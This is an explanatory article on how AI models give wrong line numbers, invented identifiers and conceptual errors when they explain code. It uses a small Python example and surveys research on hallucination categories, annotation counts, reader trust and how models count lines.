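# Wrong line numbers, function names and other invented details in AI explanations of code

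## What a factual detail in a code explanation is

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can describe in ordinary prose what source code does. Programmers ask them to explain somebody else's project, summarise a function (a named block of code that other code can run by using its name), comment on a proposed change, or answer a question such as where a website checks passwords. The replies mix general statements about behaviour with specifics such as a function's name, the file that holds it and the line on which it starts. Each of these specifics is a grounded detail, meaning that a reader can check it against the source. Models sometimes get these details wrong, and an invented function can look the same in a reply as a real one. The usual word for this is hallucination, which refers to fluent output that the source or the facts do not support.

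The file orders.py is a small made-up Python example to check details against. The line numbers on the left are for the reader and are not part of the file.

```
 1  TAX = 0.2
 2
 3  # Work out what customers owe
 4
 5  def compute_total(orders):
 6      total = 0
 7      for order in orders:
 8          if order["active"]:
 9              total += order["price"]
10      return total * (1 + TAX)
```

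Line 1 sets a tax rate of 20 per cent. The function starts on line 5. It loops through a list of orders, adds up the prices of the active ones, and multiplies the sum by 1.2 on line 10. For two active orders priced at 10 and 30 and an inactive one at 50, the result is 48.

Suppose two models explain the file. Explanation A reads, "calculate_total, defined at line 7, adds the active prices and then tax." Explanation B reads, "compute_total, defined at line 5, taxes each order before checking that it is active."

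Explanation A gets details wrong, since the file contains no calculate_total and line 7 is the start of the loop, but its reader still comes away with the right idea of the code. Explanation B gives the correct name and line but says the code taxes each order inside the loop, when it actually taxes the sum once, after the loop has finished. The total is the same either way, but a programmer who trusted B and wanted to exempt children's clothes from tax would look inside the loop for a step that is not there. B contains a conceptual error, a wrong account of what the code does or why. Real tools can also make one kind of error without the other. In *Why AI Code Review Tools Keep Commenting on Lines That Don't Exist*, a developer writing as shy The describes review comments that identified a genuine problem but pointed to the wrong line.

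### Kinds of grounded detail

Five kinds of detail account for most of what a reader can look up in this way.

| Detail | True of orders.py | False of orders.py |
|---|---|---|
| Line number or range | The function occupies lines 5 to 10 | The function starts at line 7 |
| File path | orders.py | billing/orders.py |
| Identifier | compute_total, TAX | calculate_total |
| Signature or type | compute_total takes one input, orders | compute_total takes orders and a tax rate |
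| Quoted value | TAX is 0.2 | TAX is 0.25 |

An identifier is any name the code gives a function, variable, class or file. GitHub's *explore a codebase*, a help page for its Copilot assistant, uses "symbol" for a named entity of this kind. A signature is a function's name together with the inputs it takes and, in many languages, their types, such as whole number or text.

Researchers have recorded false details of several of these kinds. Arafat (2025), in *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension*, asked three models about Python projects without supplying the code. ChatGPT cited a file, auth/validator.py, that did not exist, and Code Llama placed the code for building redirects at lines 800 to 850 of a file that ends at line 664. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) describes a model that invented an identifier while reviewing a change.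 It recommended the name orderPath "instead of orderPathKey", although orderPathKey was nowhere in the change. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an invented type from a collection of summaries of Java code. One method was named int16, and the model Llama3-70B described a data type called int16, which Java does not have. Go and some other languages do have it, and Maharaj and colleagues suspect that the model mixed up the languages.

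Lists of these details differ. Maharaj and colleagues count classes, variables, functions, libraries, values, data types and web-page tags as code entities, group file names with ordinary-language terms, and have no label for line numbers. That is reasonable because each of their summaries describes one short piece of code. Line references matter more in a large project, where the reader has to find the code before judging the claim. Arafat wants every claim to include a line reference, in a form such as routing/map.py:498-512, so that a developer can go straight to the code and check the claim. OpenAI's instructions to its coding agent Codex, in a copy that Tech Dev Notes republished, also require the relevant start line whenever the model refers to a file.

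### How source code reaches a model

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models, so a token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and a name like compute_total usually takes more than one. The model writes its answer one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. This process does not by itself involve looking up names in a file.

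The model can draw on its training and its context. Training on a huge body of text gives it general knowledge, including a lot about how programmers tend to name things. The context is the text available to it when it answers, which includes the question, the conversation so far, and any code provided with them. Anthropic compares the context to working memory. If the ten lines of orders.py are in the context, the model can copy compute_total from line 5. If they are not, it can still write something plausible about a function that totals orders, and calculate_total is a plausible name for one.

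How the code reaches the model, if it does, matters a good deal. The simplest way is for the user to paste it in, or to open a file in a tool that passes the contents along, as Copilot does on GitHub's website. This works for a file or a small project. For anything larger, software usually searches the project and passes along the pieces that seem relevant, which is called retrieval. *How Copilot understands your workspace*, part of the documentation for the widely used code editor Visual Studio Code, describes both methods. Copilot can read a small project whole. In a larger one, it searches by meaning, exact text or file name, then opens the files that look useful. According to the documentation, an index of the project helps to find snippets but does not put the entire project into each request, the search may miss relevant files, and users should review the answers against the source.

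A model opens files with tools, which are commands it can issue and whose output is added to its context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Read command returns a file's contents with line numbers, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. If the file is too long, Read returns the first part and a notice that the view is partial. Another command, Grep, searches for a pattern and by default returns only the paths of matching files. The model has to select a different output mode to see the matching lines and their numbers. After looking at the same project, one model may therefore have numbered lines of code in its context while another has only a list of file names.

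The remaining possibility is that the model never receives the code. Arafat's three models gave answers even though they had not received it.

### Diffs and syntax trees

Tools that review changes, or that write the short messages with which programmers record them, often give the model a diff in place of the file. A diff lists the lines removed and added between two versions, with a few unchanged lines around them. If somebody raised the tax rate in orders.py to 25 per cent, the diff would look like this:

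```
@@ -1,4 +1,4 @@
-TAX = 0.2
+TAX = 0.25
 
 # Work out what customers owe
 
```

A minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign the new one. The header between the @ signs shows that this excerpt covers four lines of the old file and four of the new, both starting at line 1. No other line carries a number, so finding a line's number means counting from the header. The function's name is missing too, so a model with only this diff in its context cannot read off the name compute_total, though the change affects what compute_total returns. Liu and colleagues suspect that such input makes hallucination more likely, because it is fragmentary and shows old and new code side by side.

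Ordinary software reads code in another way. A parser, the part of a programming language's machinery that works out the grammar of a program, turns the file into a syntax tree, in which each element sits inside the element that contains it. Python comes with a module for this purpose, which Löwis and Brandl, in *ast*, document. Simplified, the tree for orders.py is:

```
line 1   assignment: TAX
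line 5   function: compute_total, with input orders
line 6       assignment: total
line 7       loop: order in orders
line 8           condition
line 9               addition to total
line 10      return
```

The parser's tree leaves out the comment on line 3 because it does nothing when the program runs. The tree lists every defined name with its position. The parser involves no guesswork and produces the same tree each time it runs on the same code. The tree doesn't show what the function is for, which is why people ask a language model.

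### Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination

Research on hallucination borrowed much of its vocabulary from work on summarising news articles. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. The paper calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents something in the document and extrinsic if it adds something the document never mentioned. In the now common wording of *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it.

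Extrinsic material can therefore be true. An explanation of orders.py might add that 0.2 is the standard rate of value-added tax in the United Kingdom. This is correct, but it has no basis in the file, which does not mention a country.

Maharaj and colleagues apply the distinction to code. If a summary uses a name that does not occur in the code, they class the sentence containing it as extrinsic. If the name does occur but the summary describes it incorrectly, the error is intrinsic. One of their examples has both kinds of error. A Java method called getJobID takes a job name and returns −1, but the model's summary said that it connects to a database, looks up the job's ID there and stores a "jobStatus". The model misdescribed the ID, which is in the code, and invented the database and the status.

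An intrinsic error can be either a wrong detail or a wrong understanding of the code. In explanation A, the name calculate_total is extrinsic, but the detail "defined at line 7" is intrinsic, because line 7 exists and contains something else. Explanation B's false statement about tax is also intrinsic, but it is a conceptual error.

The terms also vary between authors. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the original idea to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucination relative to the model's training data and calls a failure to stick to the input intrinsic. Under that definition, calculate_total would presumably count as intrinsic instead, because the model had the file when it wrote the name. Liu and colleagues put conflicts with the code, including the invented orderPathKey,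 in a single class called "input inconsistency". The older sense is more useful for explanations of code because readers can open the source and check it.

### Invented functions in generated code

Models also invent details when they write code, and this problem is better known. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gives the example of a program that imports torchtext.secure_tokenizers, a module that does not exist. It contrasts this with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong boundary in a sorting routine. A programmer can fix the routine because the algorithm is real, but no debugging can make the invented import work.

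Invented names in code tend to cause errors when the code runs. If a model writes `from orders import calculate_total` and `orders` contains no such function, Python stops at that line with an ImportError. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) matches other inventions to the errors they typically raise, such as a ModuleNotFoundError for a library that does not exist. The programmer Simon Willison argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (March 2025) that running the code exposes an invented method at once, which amounts to "a powerful form of fact checking for free". The programmer can then fix the fault or give the error message back to the model, and coding agents that run their own code often fix it without help. Willison was more worried about code that runs without an error but does the wrong thing.

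The argument holds for names on the path the program takes. Python looks up an ordinary function call only when it reaches it, so an invented function in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed, and Willison himself warns about branches that nobody has run. Wrong values are harder to catch because they needn't crash the program, as when TAX is 0.25. A model may embed a plausible but wrong constant, and according to *Refusing the Impossible*, evaluation by tests does not detect it.

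An explanation gets no such test. The error in Explanation A could go unnoticed in a project's documentation for years while orders.py kept working, until somebody searched for calculate_total. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the audience, since machines must parse and execute code, whereas people interpret prose. Willison drew the same contrast, remarking that readers of prose need a critical eye and some skill at checking facts.

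Software can check grounded details in prose, although some researchers conclude that the automatic methods which work on generated code are no use there. Liu and colleagues write that static analysis (examining code without running it) and execution do not apply to natural-language output, and *HalluJudge* (2026) takes the same view of review comments. Its example is a comment warning of an SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, on a change that involved no database query. A compiler cannot detect that error. But software can compare the name calculate_total in explanation A with the names in the syntax tree and find it missing, which is roughly how Maharaj and colleagues begin their check, though explanation B would pass that comparison.

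## How a wrong detail differs from a wrong understanding of the code

An explanation can be right or wrong about the details, and right or wrong about the idea of the code, which gives four combinations. Explanations A and B of orders.py are examples of two of these, and swapping the details between them gives the other two.

| | Right idea | Wrong idea |
|---|---|---|
| **Right details** | "compute_total, defined at line 5, adds the active prices and then tax" | Explanation B: "compute_total, defined at line 5, taxes each order before checking that it is active" |
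| **Wrong details** | Explanation A: "calculate_total, defined at line 7, adds the active prices and then tax" | "calculate_total, defined at line 7, taxes each order before checking that it is active" |

Correcting the name and line number in the bottom right-hand explanation would turn it into explanation B, which is easier to believe but just as wrong about the tax. A longer explanation can contain all four combinations, so it makes more sense to judge each statement separately than to judge the reply as a whole.

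### Causes, checks and harm

A model can understand the code in orders.py and still get the function's name or starting line wrong, because it has to give the exact string or number. Explaining when the code applies the tax requires understanding that line 10 is outside the loop, and a model can miss that even if it names compute_total correctly.

Looking up a detail, such as the function name or line number in A, takes almost no understanding of the code. Checking B means reasoning about the code or running it, and a programmer who runs it and checks only the final result would miss the error. With active orders of 10 and 30, taxing each one separately gives 12 and 36, which add up to the same 48 that the real function returns. To see the difference, the programmer has to look at an intermediate value, such as `total` just before line 10. Printing it there gives 40, but would give 48 if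 the loop had already added the tax.

When models are given impossible tasks, their errors are often only in the prose. *Refusing the Impossible* tested 17 models on programming requests that no correct code could satisfy, such as using a package that does not exist. In 43 per cent of the hallucinated responses, the code compiled and ran, and only the comments or the explanation made a false claim. Because these requests were deliberately impossible, the figure may be very different for ordinary questions about real code.

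A wrong detail usually wastes the reader's time. Arafat reports that a developer searched for the invented file auth/validator.py before realising that it did not exist. A failed search at least reveals the mistake. A wrong detail does more damage when the reader has no reason to look it up, or when it leads to something real. If an explanation gave the tax rate as 0.25, a reader who relied on it would quote a customer 50 instead of 48. A line reference to a neighbouring function sends the reader to code that may look relevant. An invented package name can be a security risk, because attackers can register the name and wait for somebody to install it, a practice that *Refusing the Impossible* calls slopsquatting.

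A conceptual error leads to bad decisions about the code. Someone who believed B and wanted to know how much tax the shop charges might include the inactive order of 50 and get 18, when the real figure is 8. This is why conceptual errors are often more serious, but it depends on what the reader wants. A programmer who only needs to find the function is better off with B than with A.

### Correct names with the wrong behaviour

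An explanation can also say that a real function does something it doesn't, as B does with compute_total. Maharaj and colleagues give several examples from summaries of Java code, including one of a short method called getString, which fetches a value from a set of database results. Its single statement returns the value, and its opening line declares that it may throw an SQLException, which signals a database problem in Java. The model Granite-20B wrote that the method first checks whether the results are missing and throws an SQLException if they are, but the method contains no such check.

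A second method borrows a database connection and then returns it. If the database client reports an error, the error-handling code sets the variable `success` to false and then calls `returnBrokenResource`. CodeLlama-7B wrote that the method calls `returnBrokenResource` if `success` is false. Maharaj and colleagues treat this as a misread condition, and the code never tests `success` before that call. But the call only happens after `success` has become false, so a reader would still understand the code almost correctly. Deciding whether an explanation reflects a wrong understanding of the code can take judgement, even when the code is available to check.

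Sometimes a single phrase is both a false detail and a misunderstanding of the code. One programmer had left an old search pattern, for text of the form name=value, in a comment. The pattern the program uses matches single words with optional semicolons after them. Llama3-70B described the input as name-value pairs. Readers can find the error by checking the pattern in use, but those who don't will misunderstand what the method accepts.

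A correct name can even cause a misunderstanding of the code. One model described a database lookup in getJobID, a method that only returns −1. Maharaj and colleagues think the model was guessing from the method's name.

### Where researchers draw the line

Research on generated code also separates errors from hallucinations, but researchers define the difference in different ways. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) defines a code hallucination as generated code that is grammatical or even plausible but does not run as expected or fails to meet its requirements. It defines a code error as a problem that makes a program stop. Under these definitions, every error is a hallucination, but a program that finishes with the wrong answer is only a hallucination.

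Tian and colleagues look for hallucinations by running the code on test cases and comparing the results with the expected ones. They sort the failures into four groups:

- *Mapping* covers confusion about data types and structures, such as asking for an item that a list does not have.
- *Naming* covers undefined variables and modules that do not exist.
- *Resource* covers code that runs out of memory or exceeds numerical limits.
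- *Logic* covers code that runs but gives the wrong result, as well as output that collapses into repetition or nonsense.

*Refusing the Impossible* defines an error as a flaw in code that uses real components for a task that can be done. A hallucination instead relies on a thing or property that does not exist, or makes a claim that cannot be true. The paper's test is whether a perfect debugger could repair the code while keeping the algorithm, the libraries and anything else the code is built on. Such a debugger could fix the wrong sorting boundary mentioned earlier, but not the invented import.

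Both definitions concern code that a model writes, so to apply them to A and B, suppose a model wrote code that matched each explanation. A program that tried to import calculate_total from orders.py would stop, so the invented name would be both an error and a hallucination for Tian and colleagues. A's wrong line number has no real counterpart, since Python programs don't normally call a function by its line number. A function that taxed each order inside the loop, as B describes, would return 48 and pass an ordinary test of its output. It would count as neither an error nor a hallucination, even though B is the explanation that misunderstands the code.

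The definition in *Refusing the Impossible* clearly covers the name calculate_total, because no such function exists. The wrong line number is harder to classify, since line 7 is real and changing the 7 to a 5 leaves the explanation grounded in the same file. B's claim about the tax is a hallucination by the definition, because it is false, but an error by the perfect-debugger test, because an editor could correct the sentence without replacing the function, the file or anything else it refers to. The paper's treatment of a borderline case supports calling B's claim a hallucination. If a model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose, that may be only an error, but if it claims behaviour that the function does not have, the paper counts that as a hallucination.

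*Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) sorts hallucinations in generated code into 3 main categories and 12 specific ones, while Tian and colleagues use 4 main categories and 8 specific ones. Research on code summaries comes closer to separating wrong details from wrong ideas. *Hallucinations in LLM based Code Summarization Unveiling Detection and Mitigation* separates explicit hallucinations, which can be identified by checking the named entities, from logical ones. Its dataset pairs original snippets with versions whose meaning the researchers changed to provoke logical hallucinations.

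The hallucination rate a paper reports depends on how it defines hallucination. Tian and colleagues count a sorting routine with a wrong boundary as a hallucination, but *Refusing the Impossible* does not, so their rates are not comparable.

### The CodeSumEval dataset

Maharaj and colleagues measured errors in explanations directly, using a dataset called CodeSumEval. They did the work in 2024 and published it at a conference in July 2025. The seven models it covers, from the Llama 3, CodeLlama, Mistral and IBM Granite families, are well behind those programmers use at the end of 2026, but the error counts are still useful for seeing how errors spread through an explanation.

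The researchers took 600 Java snippets from CodeXGLUE, a collection drawn from open-source GitHub projects. They asked each model for a detailed summary of the code's inputs and outputs, its business purpose and how it works. Eight Java experts checked the summaries. Checking one took 30 minutes or more on average, partly because the experts often had to consult online documentation, so the team kept only about a tenth of the material.

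A language model first listed the names in each summary, and the annotators corrected the list. They then read the sentences about each name and labelled the description correct, incorrect or irrelevant. "Irrelevant" meant that the sentences did not really describe that name. Two separate groups labelled 4,354 of the descriptions, and their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

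| What the annotators judged | Result | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a name (9,933) | Correct | 9,024 | 90.8% |
| | Incorrect | 303 | 3.1% |
| | Irrelevant | 606 | 6.1% |
| Whole summaries (411) | At least one incorrect description | 130 | 31.6% |
| | No incorrect description | 281 | 68.4% |

Only about 3 per cent of the descriptions were wrong, but nearly a third of the summaries contained a wrong one. That is possible because each summary had about 24 descriptions, and a single error was enough to spoil it. In fact, if errors fell independently, even more of the summaries would have had one:

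1 − (1 − 303/9,933)^(9,933/411) ≈ 0.53

About 53 per cent of the summaries (217) would then have contained an error, but only 130 did. The errors cluster, averaging 2.3 in each affected summary. The 53 per cent is a little too high because the calculation treats every summary as equally long, but the gap between 217 and 130 is wide.

We can expect incorrect descriptions to cluster somewhat, because a model that misunderstands a piece of code may describe several parts of it wrongly. Some methods are also harder to describe than others, and some models are weaker. How the errors are counted adds to the clustering, since one false sentence that mentions three names can count as three incorrect descriptions. B's single mistake, for example, involves the tax, the orders and the check for active ones. A wrong description is therefore a reason to be more suspicious of the rest of the same summary.

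The label "incorrect" covers both false details, such as the nonexistent Java type int16, and conceptual errors, so the 3 per cent figure combines the two. The figure also excludes wrong line numbers, because the dataset does not label them.

The annotators attributed 52.1 per cent of the errors they found to code complexity, which includes long code, a large vocabulary of operations and many branches. They attributed 13.2 per cent to name bias, in which a model relies on what a name suggests instead of what the code does. They attributed the remaining 34.7 per cent to either insufficient knowledge, the second-largest cause overall, or misleading text such as an outdated comment. The false account of SQLException is an example of insufficient knowledge. These shares depend on the annotators' judgement, and it is hard to tell from a model's output why it went wrong. If the shares are roughly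 right, about half of the errors came from trouble following the code, and a list of valid names would have prevented few of those.

#### Names that do not appear in the code

Maharaj and colleagues also searched each snippet for the code names in its summary, as the first stage of an error detector they built. This comes closer to measuring mistakes like the calculate_total in explanation A. The search found no match for 8.7 to 19.6 per cent of the names, depending on the model.

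| Model that wrote the summary | Names with no match in the code |
|---|---|
| Granite-20B | 19.6% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 19.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 12.8% |
| Granite-34B | 12.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 8.7% |

The models did invent some of these names. One method could throw a HubException, and its summary described a "Hub" API and a "Hub database" that had no basis in the code. But the percentages overstate how often models invent names. Mistral-7B responded to one snippet with a longer implementation of the same method, and the search flagged the new names in it although the summary was not necessarily wrong. The search also compares text literally, so it cannot match "prepared statement" to the Java name PreparedStatement, even though a programmer would understand the phrase. (The software may also fail to recognise such a phrase as a name, and then it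 is never checked.) A summary can also correctly mention a standard part of Java that the snippet does not name.

In a side experiment that shows invention more clearly, the researchers had the seven models list the names in existing summaries, which requires copying and very little understanding of code. Names that were not in the summary made up 35.7 per cent of those listed by CodeLlama-7B and 0.15 per cent of those listed by Llama3-70B, and the other five models were all below 9 per cent. Even models of the same period evidently differed a great deal in how faithfully they copied names.

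### Whether precise references raise readers' trust

A reader may take a line number as a sign that the model has looked at the file. If so, a wrong line number does harm beyond sending people to the wrong place, because it makes the rest of the explanation more convincing. Similarly, in eyewitness research, some mock jurors have found a witness who recalled more minor details more credible, because they assumed the witness had a better memory. This effect is not dependable, however, and Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* notes that Bell and Jones (1994) found no significant effect of minor details on judgements of honesty in four studies.

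The closest evidence on AI answers comes from web citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, others one or five, and for part of the group the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

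Random citations also raised trust, but by less. After allowing for differences between participants, Ding and colleagues estimate that having a citation added 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and that its being random took away 0.27, leaving a small gain of about 0.13. The experiment varied only the citations and did not plant errors in the answers, so it shows that an irrelevant reference can make people trust an answer more, but not that it makes them believe a false one.

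Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 per cent), and checking meant only hovering over a number to see the web address. People who checked an answer tended to trust it less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. When they checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also notes that people often don't check the sources they are given.

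The number of references is a poor guide to accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no statistically significant correlation between how often they cited sources and how often they were right. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate and came third for accuracy, while GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate and came fifth. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

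References may still help readers if they lead to usable evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations on their own made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when citations were provided or when the incorrect explanations were visibly inconsistent. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier work in which even incorrect explanations increased people's reliance on AI recommendations.

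The strongest result in favour of references is from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, November 2026). In this study, 90 people rated ten statements, four of them false, about visits to a shopping website. The scale ran from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements, a second also saw the program code behind them, and a third saw a panel with the steps and results of the calculation.

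| What people saw | Average rating of true statements | Average rating of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statements and code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statements and linked calculation | 2.79 | −2.17 |

With no supporting material, people rated the false statements as fairly accurate. With the linked calculation, they clearly disbelieved them, but they had a large hint because the display marked each false statement and the conflicting result in red. An ordinary line reference has no red mark unless software has already found the error. Someone reading an explanation next to its source is more like the group that saw code. That group could use the code to find the errors, but nothing pointed them out, and on average they were undecided about the false statements.

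In these experiments, a link led either to a random web page or to the real calculation. A wrong line number, by contrast, usually leads to real code from the right project, which may look relevant enough to pass a quick check. Research on programmers has not yet settled how much this matters. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that fuller explanations increased software engineers' trust in an AI reviewer, although the engineers who got the fullest explanations rejected more of its recommendations. The study did not test whether explanations help people catch bad recommendations. According to the paper, that would take an experiment with deliberately flawed recommendations. A similar experiment on wrong references could show programmers explanation A with and without its line number and compare how many believe it.

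## Why models give wrong line numbers

A model can copy a function's name, such as compute_total, from the code in its context. It usually can't copy the function's line number, because editors display line numbers in the margin but don't store them in the source file. Unless software adds the numbers before passing the code to the model, the model has to work out where the function starts, and it can make a mistake at several points.

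The model receives the file as one sequence of tokens, with a newline character marking the end of each line. A line's number is therefore one more than the number of newlines before it. Four newlines come before `def compute_total(orders):`, so it is on line 5. Two of them end blank lines and one ends a comment. These lines do nothing when the program runs, but they still count. Skipping the blank lines would put the function on line 3, and skipping the comment as well would put it on line 2.

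Tokens make lines harder to count. Many tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, store two newlines in a row as a single token, or join a newline to the bracket or colon before it. In orders.py, where line 2 is blank, the newlines that end lines 1 and 2 may be a single token, so counting the tokens that contain a newline can give a line number that is too low.

The model then has to write its answer. Depending on the tokeniser, 498 is one token or three. If it is three, the model writes the 4 first, which rules out line 512. Ordinary generation doesn't require the model to check the finished number against the file. A range such as 498 to 512 requires two counts, and either can be wrong.

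### Research on how models count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model keeps its place in a text. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text wrapped to a fixed width, such as 40 characters. The model has to predict a newline when the next word will not fit, but it isn't told the line width or the length of each token.

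The researchers found that the model keeps a running count of the characters since the last newline. Several attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, produce a first estimate that amounts to the number of tokens since the newline multiplied by an average length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Other heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines to find the space remaining. The model then combines the space remaining with the length of the next word to decide whether to break the line. When the researchers altered the internal count, the model broke the line in a different place, which shows that it uses the count to make this decision.

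This character count restarts at each newline, whereas a line number requires counting lines from the top of the file. The closest result Gurnee and colleagues report is a set of internal signals that respond to particular rows of a table, but they did not test whether the model could state a row's number. Wrapping text also tolerates some imprecision. A probe, a simple statistical model trained to read the count from the model's internal state, was typically off by about five characters. But a line number that is off by even one would take a reader to a different statement. A follow-up on other models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks.

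In diffs, some of the attention heads that normally attend to the previous newline attended to the `@@` of the header instead. When the researchers inserted `@@` into ordinary wrapped text, the model became less likely to break the line where it should. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had a moderate effect, but a few, mostly code symbols such as `>>` and `||`, badly disrupted the prediction of line breaks. Common code symbols can therefore disrupt a model's count of characters, but the experiment doesn't show whether they also disrupt its count of lines.

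*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models by asking them to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. For lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from 30 per cent for OLMo 2 32B to 86 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B. The models made different kinds of errors. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always answered too low, whereas Qwen 2.5 32B tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B counted ten items correctly every time but eleven items only 5 per cent of the time. When the first digit of its answer for eleven items was fixed at 1, it gave a probability of 0.885 to 2 as the next digit and only 0.111 to the correct 1.

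When a model answered wrongly, the right answer was usually still present inside the model, and a probe could recover the true count in 85 to 96 per cent of cases. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, so this does not prove that the number of tokens is irrelevant, but it does not support the idea that long lines of code are harder to count than short ones.

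*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by asking questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 7.2 per cent of the time in the main test, although a probe could read the count from its internal state almost perfectly. Garcia found that the internal pattern encoding the count had almost no overlap with the patterns that make the model write digits. A little extra training, confined to the attention heads, raised accuracy on a mix of counting tasks to 83.1 per cent. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also attributes the fault to how information travels through the model.

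A wrong line number may therefore come from the last step, when the model turns a count into digits. But neither set of experiments involved lines of code, and the lists stopped at 15 items. Ait Hou and colleagues' probe did not work beyond the lengths it was trained on, so we can't tell from their result whether a model has an accurate count by line 498.

Writing out intermediate steps should help, because a model that lists the lines with their numbers can copy the last number it wrote. Garcia gives this explanation for the benefit of step-by-step prompting. However, reasoning before answering does not always help. In the list experiment, a version of Qwen 32B trained to do so counted common words correctly 45 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for the ordinary version. Numbering every line in a file of several hundred lines also requires the model to write out most of the file.

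### Line numbers in a diff

Working out a line's number from the header of a diff takes arithmetic as well as counting. Suppose orders.py belongs to a shop whose checkout code sets a shipping charge and then forgets to add it. A programmer fixes this and makes shipping free for large orders:

```
@@ -42,7 +42,9 @@
 def amount_due(orders):
     total = compute_total(orders)
     shipping = 5
-    return total
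+    if total > 100:
+        shipping = 0
+    return total + shipping
 
 # Print the receipt
 def print_receipt(orders):
```

The part of the header after the minus sign describes the old file, where this excerpt starts at line 42 and covers seven lines. The part after the plus sign describes the new file, where it also starts at line 42 but covers nine. These totals can be checked by adding the six unchanged lines to the one deleted line for the old file, and to the three added lines for the new file.

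The new line number of `return total + shipping` is 42 plus the number of unchanged and added lines before it, leaving out the deleted line. There are three unchanged lines and two added lines, so the number is 42 + 3 + 2 = 47. The last column of this table shows the result when the deleted line is counted too.

| Line in the diff | Old file | New file | New file, miscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `def amount_due(orders):` | 42 | 42 | 42 |
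| `total = compute_total(orders)` | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| `shipping = 5` | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| `return total` (deleted) | 45 | none | 45 |
| `if total > 100:` (added) | none | 45 | 46 |
| `shipping = 0` (added) | none | 46 | 47 |
| `return total + shipping` (added) | none | 47 | 48 |
| blank line | 46 | 48 | 49 |
| `# Print the receipt` | 47 | 49 | 50 |
| `def print_receipt(orders):` | 48 | 50 | 51 |

Every line number after the deleted line is now one too high. A review comment about the new return statement would appear beside line 48, which is blank. The error grows by one with each deleted line until the next header resets the count.

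A model can also use the old file's line numbers by mistake, which puts print_receipt on line 48 instead of line 50, where it is in the new file. Git, which produces most diffs, may print the heading of the surrounding function after the second @@. That heading shows where the excerpt belongs in the file but isn't part of the excerpt, so counting it as a line would again make every number one too high.

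### Counting from 0 or from the start of an excerpt

Editors and error messages normally number lines from 1. Many programming languages number list items from 0, however, and some tools number lines that way too, such as the Language Server Protocol, which editors use to exchange information with programming tools. Python's syntax tree numbers lines from 1 but columns from 0.

A system that counts lines from 0 puts compute_total on line 4. If a model repeats this number, the reader opens orders.py at a blank line. If a model instead gives 5 to a tool that counts from 0, the tool returns `total = 0`, the line after the intended one.

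An excerpt causes a larger shift. If the model receives only the function, without the four lines above it, the final return statement is on line 6 of what it has been given and on line 10 of the file. The conversion is easy for software that knows where the excerpt begins:

line in file = first line of excerpt + line in excerpt − 1 = 5 + 6 − 1 = 10

These shifts are the same for every line, so one correction fixes them all, whereas a miscount can vary from line to line and can't be corrected by a rule.

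### FLAME and the marking of faulty lines

The largest measured drop in performance from asking models for line numbers comes from research on fault localisation, which means finding the lines responsible for a program's failure. *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLAME, a system for students whose programs fail their tests. FLAME finds suspicious lines and explains what is wrong with each. The researchers argued that models are bad at reporting positions as numbers, so they had the model mark the lines in the code instead.

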